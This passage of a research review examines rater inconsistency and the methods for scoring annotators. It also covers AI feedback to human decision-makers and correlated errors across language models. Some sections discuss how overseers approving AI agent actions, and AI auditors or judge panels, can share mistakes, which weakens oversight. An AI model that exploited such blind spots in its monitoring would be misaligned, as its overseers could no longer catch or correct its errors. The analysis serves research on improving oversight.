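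The choice of language model somewhat affected which raters were marked inconsistent. When each model marked the less predictable half of raters as inconsistent, any two models agreed on roughly three quarters to four fifths of that half. Dutta and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but models trained on similar text may also wrongly mark the same people as inconsistent. They acknowledge that bias in the models could distort the scores, and that ARTICLE has no robust way to distinguish justified disagreement from inconsistency. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that other algorithms were least accurate at predicting dissenters. If the same is true of ARTICLE, it might mark dissenters with unfamiliar reasons as inconsistent, even though it is meant to protect them.

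A careless rater can also pass by being predictable, for example by marking every comment offensive, and real spammers often behave like this. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested MACE, CrowdTruth and a filter based on kappa on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers through quality checks. Those checks had identified 19 of 123 raters in DICES and 40 of 207 in a survey of online workers. Most of the spammers' labels looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time.

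Filters based on agreement are bad at catching such people, because someone who always picks the most common label agrees with most of the others. Instead, the filters often removed sincere people who disagreed. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues note that the original quality checks could have misclassified some people. Their study is still better evidence than a test of how predictable the remaining labels are, because it compares the filters with outside information about who was careless.

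### Giving unreliable raters less weight in training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) applies these estimates to the training of language models. The researchers object that ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote between two answers the same as a 5–0 vote. They use Dawid–Skene to estimate each rater's reliability and the true preference in each comparison, which can be a tie. They drop the ties and give the remaining comparisons more weight if the reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51.

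Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were trained on 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The table shows how often the trained models beat an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. SimPO and IPO are alternatives to direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Training method | Llama, ordinary | Llama, with reliability | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
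| DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% |

Of the six differences, only the gains for Llama with DPO and for Qwen with SimPO are statistically significant. Results on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, were more consistently positive.

It is less clear that the gains come from knowing which raters are reliable. The method drops 29% of the comparisons as ties, while simple averaging drops 12%. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the comparisons in which raters reported the least confidence, Llama with DPO reached 45.2%, which recovered about half of the improvement. A fairer test would drop the same number of closely split comparisons without estimating anyone's reliability.

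Results from a second dataset, HelpSteer2, add to the doubt. It doesn't record who gave each rating, so the researchers treated all first-listed ratings as one person's, all second-listed ratings as another's, and so on. Some of the largest gains came from this dataset, even though its reliability scores can't describe individual people. In the first dataset, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had rated very few comparisons.

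Neither benchmark measures what happens to minority preferences. The method assumes that every comparison has a true preference, so a rater who consistently wants something different loses influence. Many of the comparisons that would reveal her view are dropped as ties.

### Texts on which models disagree

Another approach is to identify the difficult items before scoring the raters. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or contains negative campaigning. For each task, 13 language models and the three researchers labelled the same 100 texts using the same written instructions. The researchers didn't discuss difficult cases.

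They measured how far the models disagreed about a text with this formula, in which p is the share of models that answer yes:

disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

The measure of disagreement among the models is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where people agreed most, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three people were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them. The other seven studies gave almost the same result. 165 online workers, who each labelled 20 texts, also disagreed more about the texts that divided the models.

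Models therefore tend to disagree where people disagree, but the signal is imperfect. The average would be 0.250 if the models split evenly on half of the texts that divide people and were unanimous on the other half. The tasks also involved political texts, not the harm or helpfulness of AI answers.

Clearer instructions helped considerably in the one study where researchers tried them. The researchers added firmer definitions and guidance on mixed cases to the instructions for a task about an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the three human raters, on a chance-corrected scale like kappa, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. All three had co-written the study and seen the texts before, which could explain some of the rise. But most of the recent models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed more with the human raters under the new instructions. Two older, smaller models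 did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow.

A developer could use disagreement among models to separate ambiguous items from careless raters. Suppose several models label 200 chatbot answers and disagree about 40 of them, and one rater disagrees with most of her colleagues on 30 answers. If she were clicking at random, about six of those 30 would be among the 40 the models disagreed about. If 20 of the 30 are, she is probably reading carefully, and the developer should look at the scoring guide.

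The reverse inference is weaker. If most of her departures are on answers that the models find clear, she may be careless, or she may see something that her colleagues and the models miss. Before treating her as careless, the developer should check whether her departures share a subject. If she were clicking at random, they would be spread across subjects, but if she has a settled view, nearly all of them might be on one subject, such as jokes about disability.

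Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree and revise the instructions until further revision stops helping. They suggest not forcing a label on the texts that remain ambiguous and reporting a range instead, which shows the disagreement without scoring anyone as wrong. For example, if 150 of 1,000 answers are clearly harmful and another 100 could reasonably go either way, the harm rate is between 15% and 25%.

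### What would decide between the methods

The methods treat two kinds of rater very differently: those who consistently apply an unusual standard, and those who mark everything as harmful without reading it.

| Method | Steady dissenter | Rater who marks everything harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene, including its use in training | Usually scored as unreliable | Labels count for almost nothing |
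| NUTMEG | Kept if the rater's group shares the view | Labels count for almost nothing |
| Severity model | Ranking of answers kept, strictness removed | Scored as extremely severe |
| ARTICLE | Kept if a language model can learn the pattern | Passes |
| Disagreement between models | Protected only on items that divide the models | Stands out on clearly safe items |

To choose between these methods, a developer needs to identify the careless raters and the steady dissenters using evidence that doesn't depend on agreement with others. The developer can find careless raters by including questions with obvious answers and tracking the time spent on each item, and can find steady dissenters by hiding repeated items and testing raters' stated reasons. Each method then scores the raters without this information. Suppose 10 of 100 raters are careless, another 10 are steady dissenters, and each method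 must remove 10 people. A method that removes eight careless raters, one dissenter and one other rater is clearly better than one that removes five careless raters and five dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues ran only half of this test because they had known spammers but no separately identified dissenters.

The developer should also train a model on each method's labels and test each model against labels from new raters whom no method has filtered. For questions with no objective answer, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that evaluators should score a model against one rater at a time and average the scores. Scoring it against the majority would favour methods that discard the minority.

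For questions that do have an objective answer, such as a safe drug dose, human labels may not be enough to judge a model's accuracy. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which 90% of the human labels are correct. A perfect model scores 90% against them, but a model that is right only 80% of the time can get the same score if it repeats all of the human mistakes. The developer needs the actual answers for at least some of these questions.

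The average should also come with a separate figure for the dissenters. If a new method raises the trained model's agreement with 90 raters from 70% to 74% but lowers its agreement with the ten dissenters from 60% to 40%, the overall average still rises, from 69% to 70.6%.

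## Whether machine feedback makes decisions more consistent and more correct

An AI auditor can flag an unusual decision for the person who made it to review. They may correct a mistake, but they may also give up a sound judgment because few others share it. Both changes increase agreement, so a test of this feedback has to measure accuracy as well, which is easiest when the right answers are known.

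### Pricing 30 apartments

Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, ran a test of this kind on apartment prices. They recruited Americans online and had 643 participants after dropping 17 who failed an attention check. Each person practised on ten apartments on New York's Upper West Side and learned the real asking price after each guess. They then priced 30 more from a few facts, such as floor area and number of bedrooms, without learning the answers. Finally, they reviewed their estimates in one of five ways, which the researchers assigned at random:

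- one at a time, without help
- one at a time, next to a price suggested by a computer model
- in 15 pairs chosen at random
- in 15 pairs that the person had ordered differently from most people
- in 15 pairs chosen in that same way, with a note that most people would order them differently

The model that suggested prices learned from the real prices of other apartments, and its average error was $143,200. The model that chose the pairs learned only from other people's comparisons. To train it, the researchers had 800 other people compare 1,000 pairs of apartments, with 20 people judging each pair. Each person said which apartment they thought cost more and how confident they were, and a completely confident vote counted five times as much as a guess. The model learned to predict the winner of this vote from the differences between the two apartments, mainly in floor area. In tests, it predicted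 the majority's choice for 98.4% of pairs. It also picked the apartment with the higher asking price 88.5% of the time, because the majority was usually right.

Thirty apartments make 435 possible pairs. If someone had priced apartment A at $600,000 and apartment B at $900,000, but the model predicted that most people would think A was more expensive, the software could show that person the two apartments side by side. It started with the pairs for which the model's confidence was highest and showed no apartment more than three times.

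| Way of reviewing | Estimates revised | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no help | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| Random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| Selected pairs | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| Selected pairs, with the majority's view | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |
| One at a time, with a suggested price | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |

The gain in accuracy is how much closer estimates moved, on average, to the asking price, and the gain in consistency is how much closer they moved to the mean of all the estimates. The changes in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so a second look did little good unless a model had chosen the pairs or suggested a price.

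People who reviewed pairs didn't see every apartment again, which lowers their figures in the second column. Of the apartments they did see, they revised 44% in random pairs, 69% in selected pairs, and 74% when the software also showed them the majority's view. Selected pairs still improved accuracy and consistency by only about 0.15 standard deviations each, while suggested prices improved accuracy by 0.53 and consistency by 0.70.

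Telling people that they differed from the majority had no significant additional effect, though the experiment could have missed a difference of about $10,000. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people who see two apartments together can already guess which one most others would think more expensive. This is encouraging for anyone who wants raters to reconsider without pressing them to conform. A developer could show a rater two chatbot answers whose harm scores seem to be in the wrong order and ask for another look. But raters who do this every week would probably work out how the software chooses the pairs, and would then know that most others had disagreed with them.

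Selected pairs also can't reduce level noise, only pattern noise. Someone who prices every apartment at half its value, but in the right order, never contradicts the majority's ordering, so the software has no pairs to show. The pairs can't reveal a shared bias either, and the participants tended to price the apartments too low. This probably explains why suggested prices did so much better in dollars. When the researchers looked only at how people ranked the apartments, the advantage disappeared. Mistakes in ordering fell by 20% to 22% with suggested prices and with selected pairs, with or without the note.

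The gain in accuracy depended on the majority being mostly right. If most people had misjudged which apartments were expensive, the same procedure would have prompted the better judges to reconsider. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that such tools may steer minorities towards the majority's view, and advise against using them where differences of opinion are valuable.

Advice can also fail to make decisions more consistent. In a pilot study using records from the COMPAS risk score, people received advice about defendants that was right only 58% of the time. Consistency rose in some cases and fell in others, with no significant change overall. It usually fell when people had been right at first and the advice misled them. For example, suppose 80% of people judge a defendant correctly, so that two picked at random agree 68% of the time. If the advice is wrong and a quarter of the correct group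 follow it, the split becomes 60 to 40, and two people agree only 52% of the time.

### Judges who receive a recommendation

Judges have more reason than amateur appraisers to trust their own opinion, and they often have information that an algorithm lacks. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and conclude that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing.

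The best evidence cited is the first randomised trial in a working court, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, though they may well have made many of the same decisions without it. They misjudged whether defendants would reoffend about as often as judges who didn't see the recommendation.

Older studies that weren't randomised look more favourable. In a meta-analysis the review cites, Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 of these studies and found that risk tools cut the odds of incarceration by 37%. The review calls this a small reduction, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 30% to about 21%. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. And in Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence faded over time.

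Recommendations can affect decisions more in close cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change what a judge risks by making a decision. For example, a judge may find it easier to release someone if she can point to the recommendation when something goes wrong. Her decision would then change even though she had learned nothing new about the defendant.

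Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, blame many disappointments with court algorithms on poor design. In particular, builders often neglect how judges will respond to a prediction.

Results like these concern how many defendants judges detain and how many reoffend. They don't show whether giving two judges the same recommendation makes their decisions about the same defendant more consistent. If only some judges follow the recommendation, decisions could even become less consistent.

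### Who should override an algorithm

Judges often reject an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether they are right to do so, using bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges see a risk score but make the final decision. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them reoffend or miss court, even if she predicts risk well. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

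The city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the records of more lenient judges to estimate how defendants detained by stricter ones would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin when they overrode it. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but that was only about six of the study's 62 judges.

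The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an address in another state, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

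An AI auditor could not distinguish these groups by counting overrides. To learn whose overrides improved decisions, the city needed to know what defendants did after release. A company that oversees AI agents can get similar evidence when it can later establish whether an approved action caused damage. But it would also have to run some of the blocked actions in a safe copy of the system to find out which of them were harmless.

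Angelova and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own release decisions from the recorded facts. This model did better than the weaker judges but worse than the stronger ones. It probably gained from being consistent, as simple formulas do when they outperform experts, but it couldn't use anything the best judges had noticed outside the records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar finding by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), that a model of judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

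This strongly supports the view that much inconsistency is error. It also shows the danger of giving everybody the same feedback. An auditor that pulled all 62 judges towards their typical decision would probably improve the court's overall record while making its best judges worse.

### Radiologists with AI help

Several radiologists can read the same X-ray, so researchers can measure both how accurate they are and how much they disagree. Most studies of AI assistance focus on accuracy. For example, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average accuracy unless the radiologists also had contextual information.

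Such an average can hide opposite effects on different people. If AI help cut one radiologist's error from 20 points to 10 and raised another's from 10 to 20, their average error would stay at 15. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* therefore examines individuals. In its data, 140 radiologists judged how likely patients were to have various conditions, on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without AI help. The study measures how far each radiologist's judgments were from the correct probability.

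Distance from the correct answer doesn't measure how far readers disagree with each other. Two radiologists who are each 10 points off may agree perfectly or be 20 points apart, depending on whether they err in the same direction. A study that collected several readings of each case could report both error and disagreement with little extra work.

The form of machine feedback seems to affect how much it helps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a language model's step-by-step reasoning tended to be more accurate than those who received a list of possible diagnoses or no help. This was true of both less and more experienced physicians. Help that makes everyone more accurate will usually reduce disagreement too, but accuracy figures alone don't show by how much.

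*Enhancing physicians' radiology diagnostics of COVID-19's effects on lung health* measured consistency directly. Physicians graded two chest X-rays of the same patient, taken on different days, as separate images. They also saw the two together and said whether the patient had improved. Physicians contradicted themselves if, for example, they graded the earlier image "Low" and the later one "Extreme" but said the patient was getting better. With a model's help, contradictions fell by 55.4% in one comparison and 61.1% in another.

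That is a large drop, and a developer could use the same check on raters without knowing any correct answers. For example, it could ask raters to score the harm of two chatbot answers separately and later ask them which is more harmful. But a rater who always copies the model's grade will also stop contradicting herself, even if the model is wrong.

### Why equal rates can do harm

A hospital could also pursue consistency by telling radiologists to diagnose a condition at the same rate. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found a reason not to do this in a study of pneumonia diagnoses. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the study covered 4.67 million chest X-rays from emergency rooms for American veterans. Radiologists received cases at random, yet their diagnosis rates varied widely.

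The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often also missed the most cases. If radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed it most often would have missed the fewest, so they must also have differed in skill. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains why less skilled radiologists diagnose more patients. Missing pneumonia is worse than treating a healthy person, so a radiologist who has trouble telling sick patients from healthy ones is right to err on the side of treatment.

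In an invented example, Rita and Sam each read 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia. Rita is more skilled than Sam. Their hospital then tells both to diagnose pneumonia in 180 patients, the average of how many each had diagnosed before.

| | Diagnosed | Pneumonia missed | Healthy people diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rita, using her own judgment | 110 | 5 | 15 |
| Sam, using his own judgment | 250 | 10 | 160 |
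| Rita, at the fixed rate | 180 | 3 | 83 |
| Sam, at the fixed rate | 180 | 20 | 100 |

Rita has to diagnose pneumonia in 70 more people, nearly all of them healthy. Sam has to drop the 70 diagnoses he is least sure of, and ten of those patients have pneumonia. Together they now miss 23 cases instead of 15 and diagnose 183 healthy people instead of 175. An auditor who compared only their diagnosis rates would find that level noise had disappeared.

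The same reasoning applies to people who approve an AI agent's actions. An overseer who knows little about databases may be right to reject more database commands than a specialist does. If a manager told her to approve as many as the specialist, she would let more harmful ones through. Training her, or sending those commands to the specialist, would reduce the gap between them without letting more harmful commands through. An AI assistant might do the same if it helped her understand the command.

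### Automated feedback to reviewers

Like raters of AI answers, scientists who review conference papers score the same text independently and sometimes disagree. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, two committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a large randomised trial at another such conference, ICLR 2025. Each paper had about four reviewers, who scored it from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system of five language models checked it for vague criticism, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answered. The system then sent suggestions that only the reviewer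 and the organisers could see. It had no access to the reviewer's scores, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews in the feedback group also grew by an average of 14 words more than those in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 cases. Those 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe all updated reviews.

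The feedback had little effect on scores. Before authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers with feedback changed a score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and average scores moved by similar amounts in both. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

Thakkar and colleagues' main results don't show whether reviewers of the same paper came to agree more. Their design would let them check this by comparing the spread of scores between papers whose reviews were all eligible and papers with no eligible reviews. Any effect on agreement before the authors replied was probably tiny, because the feedback led only about six reviewers in every thousand to change a score. Feedback can help a reviewer explain a harsh score more clearly without changing the score.

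The feedback improved how people explained their decisions without pushing them towards any particular one. That may be a good result, because clearer reasons help an editor see why two reviewers differ. A developer could give raters the same kind of feedback, such as by asking someone who wrote "unhelpful" to say what the answer left out. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how reviewers see such a tool in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, and report both opportunities and tensions. Surveys and interviews can show whether people find feedback useful, but not whether it makes their scores more reliable.

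### AI critiques for people who rate AI

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. To create mistakes with known locations, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them. Other contractors then reviewed the code, some from scratch and some starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete.

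CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did alone, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it wrote more complete reviews than unaided contractors and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. They commonly deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they probably helped largely by removing false alarms.

Contractors who compared critiques of the same code agreed with each other more when they could see a description of a real bug in it. A known bug gives everyone the same thing to look for. But the code without such a description often had no serious bug, which may have made the critiques harder to rank anyway. To isolate the effect, the researchers would have to show the description to a random half of the people judging the same code.

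A more recent study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested which kind of help raters should get. Online workers paid by Google DeepMind checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, for factual accuracy. The workers' majority answer was right for 80.6% of the sentences, while an AI fact-checker that could search the web was right for 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, however, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

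The researchers then gave workers ten different forms of AI help. Workers relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this evidence, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. The benefit faded as workers gained practice, and some of the forms that revealed the AI's opinion became harmful. A developer who tests a tool on new raters may therefore overestimate how useful it will be a few months later.

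Jain and colleagues judged the help by accuracy. Agreement alone would have been a poor test, because if every worker had copied the AI's verdict on the 280 difficult sentences, they would have agreed on all of them, but accuracy would have fallen from 71.3% to 60.5%.

### A trial that is still missing

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people who rate AI outputs to receive feedback on their inconsistency, then measured both their agreement and their accuracy. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scoring for teaching videos, has some of the features such a trial would need. Twelve experts from Taiwanese universities scored each video on ten dimensions before seeing the AI's scores, and could then revise their own. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale to test whether the experts would notice. They also kept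 the average of the experts' first scores as a standard that the AI hadn't influenced.

But every expert saw the AI's scores in the second round, so the design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look. In the apartment experiment, people revised 29% of their estimates with no help. A trial on AI raters would need a similar control group.

For example, a developer could have 400 raters score the same 60 chatbot answers, then randomly divide the raters into four groups. The first group would review their scores without help, and the second would review pairs of answers they had ranked differently from the majority. The third would see an AI's scores, and the fourth would see only relevant evidence, such as a page from a medical reference. A month later, all four groups would score some of the answers again without help, to show whether any improvement had lasted.

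Half of the answers should have a correct score that experts can establish, as with drug doses or code that works or fails. Some of these should be answers that most raters score incorrectly, because the apartment experiment can't show what happens when the majority is mistaken. The other half could be matters of judgment, such as how offensive a joke is. Accuracy has no clear meaning there, but the developer could identify people who held a steady minority view before the feedback and count how many gave it up.

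Suppose that reviewing selected pairs raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions where the majority was right and lowered it by 10 points where the majority was wrong. Overall accuracy would rise by 8 points if the majority were right on 90% of a developer's questions, but by only 2 points if it were right on 60%. Agreement among the raters might increase by the same amount in both cases.

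## Whether a shared adviser makes overseers wrong together

When an AI adviser gives every overseer the same suggestion, each overseer may become more accurate while their mistakes become more alike. A developer who combines several people's judgments could then gain little or even lose, although every measure of agreement would improve.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that n raters score the same answer and a developer averages their scores. If s is the typical error of each rater and r is the error correlation, then:

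squared error of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Averaging ratings removes much of the error if the raters err independently (an error correlation, r, of 0), but none of it if they all make the same mistake (r = 1). In the example below, five people rate harm from 0 to 100, first alone and then with advice from the same AI system. The advice halves each person's error but raises r to 0.8.

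| | Without advice | With shared advice |
|---|---|---|
| Error of each rater | 20 | 10 |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.8 |
| Typical gap between two raters | 28 | 6 |
| Error of the five raters' average | 8.9 | 9.2 |

Here, the advice brings the raters' scores closer together but makes their average slightly less accurate. The gap between two raters fell by more than three quarters, so an auditor that measured only agreement would report a large gain. With advice, each rater's squared error is 100, of which 80 is common to all five and 20 is her own. Averaging the five scores divides only the 20 by five, so the average has a squared error of 84. Without advice, each rater's squared error is 400, all of it her own, and averaging reduces it to 80. The difference is larger with 100 raters, whose average would be off by 2 points without advice and 9 points with it.

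An identity links a group's error on any single item to the errors of its members:

squared error of the average = members' average squared error − their average squared distance from the group's average

The last term is the group's diversity. Suppose that the correct harm score is 50 and three raters give 30, 60 and 75. Their average squared error is 375 and their diversity is 350, so the squared error of their average is 25, which means the average, 55, is 5 points off. If an adviser suggests 60 and the raters then give 58, 60 and 62, two of them are much closer to 50 than before and the third is no further away, but their average is 10 points off. More diversity doesn't always make the average more accurate, because a rater who answers at random adds to the group's diversity but usually adds even more to its members' average squared error.

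The worry disappears if only one person judges each item, because there is no average to distort and the advice cuts the error from 20 to 10. The adviser's errors could still harm a reward model trained on those judgments, because it learns from many similar items at once, and the mistakes won't cancel if the adviser misjudges every joke of a certain kind. The worry also disappears if the advice is very accurate. Even if all five raters copied the adviser exactly, they would do better than before as long as the adviser's own error was below 8.9.

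The example also assumes that raters err independently when they work alone, which real raters seldom do. If their unaided errors correlated at 0.2, their average would be off by 12 points, and the shared advice would improve it. Advice can also correct a mistake that people already share, as the suggested prices probably did for people who had valued apartments too low. Shared advice therefore needn't make a panel less accurate, but once raters have seen it, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

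### Raters who see a model's suggestions

Raters follow suggestions even on questions with several reasonable answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community discussions. The main experiment used 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers talked about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". One group worked without help. Another saw a list of labels GPT-4 suggested, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth found GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the form.

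Without help, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With the suggestions on the screen, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, and the note about AI didn't prevent this. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels unaided and 38% when the form highlighted them. The workers who saw the suggestions seem to have kept reading, since they failed attention checks about as often as the unaided group and took no less time. They also felt they understood the task better.

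Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the majority's labels. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions guided the workers. The scores rose even though neither model had improved. Unaided majorities also found only four excerpts in which a New Yorker based a decision about vaccination on data, while majorities who had seen GPT-4's list found 19.

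The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. People considering 20 labels will overlook some, and the suggestions may have reminded them. Unaided workers agreed only poorly to moderately with one another, so their majority vote is a doubtful standard too. Still, the result is a good reason not to evaluate a model against labels it helped produce. Scoring GPT-4 against labels from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions would be fairer, but only if the two models make different mistakes. They may not, because Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above its 0.44 against those of unaided people.

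### Different models, the same mistakes

Using models from several companies may not restore independence, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. One of its datasets contained the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, which would produce matching errors even among independent models.

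*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. The paper's measure works like kappa, but defines chance agreement as the level two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. It also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three fast language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Despite the difference in design, the language models made many of the same errors as the decision models. Where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their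 errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The companies' more expensive models also made these errors.

"Wrong" here means different from the human raters' label. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the models mostly scored lower than people did, which could happen if the raters followed unwritten conventions. If so, a developer who used the models to audit those raters would still have a problem, because several models would agree in flagging people who had followed the usual convention.

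Majority votes among models are less useful than they look because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

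*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to when its members' errors are correlated. It uses the survey-research formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to raters who share working conditions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

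Hard items explain part of any such correlation, since independent judges also tend to fail on the same difficult sentences. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, and the correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much. Kohli also estimates that human panels provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison is biased in people's favor, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

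Choosing models from different families does less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. If p and q are the models' rates of accepting false claims, then:

false agreement = p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, they will both accept 1% of false claims if their errors are independent and 4.2% if the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this false agreement to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both models, so that each accepts only 7% of false claims, reduces it further, to 2.8%. These correlations come from the study, which covered 15 open models and read a verdict from each model's internal activity. The average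 correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another way of reading the verdicts, it was slightly higher across families.

Correlated models cause shared human mistakes only if people adopt their errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The errors of three models correlated at 0.77 on 568 questions. This figure is hard to interpret because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro then tested whether the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open both before and after it. They did,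 but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen.

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. The crowd was also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. Online workers who label unfamiliar excerpts have more reason to follow a model, and Schroeder's workers did follow one.

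### An auditor that resembles the agent

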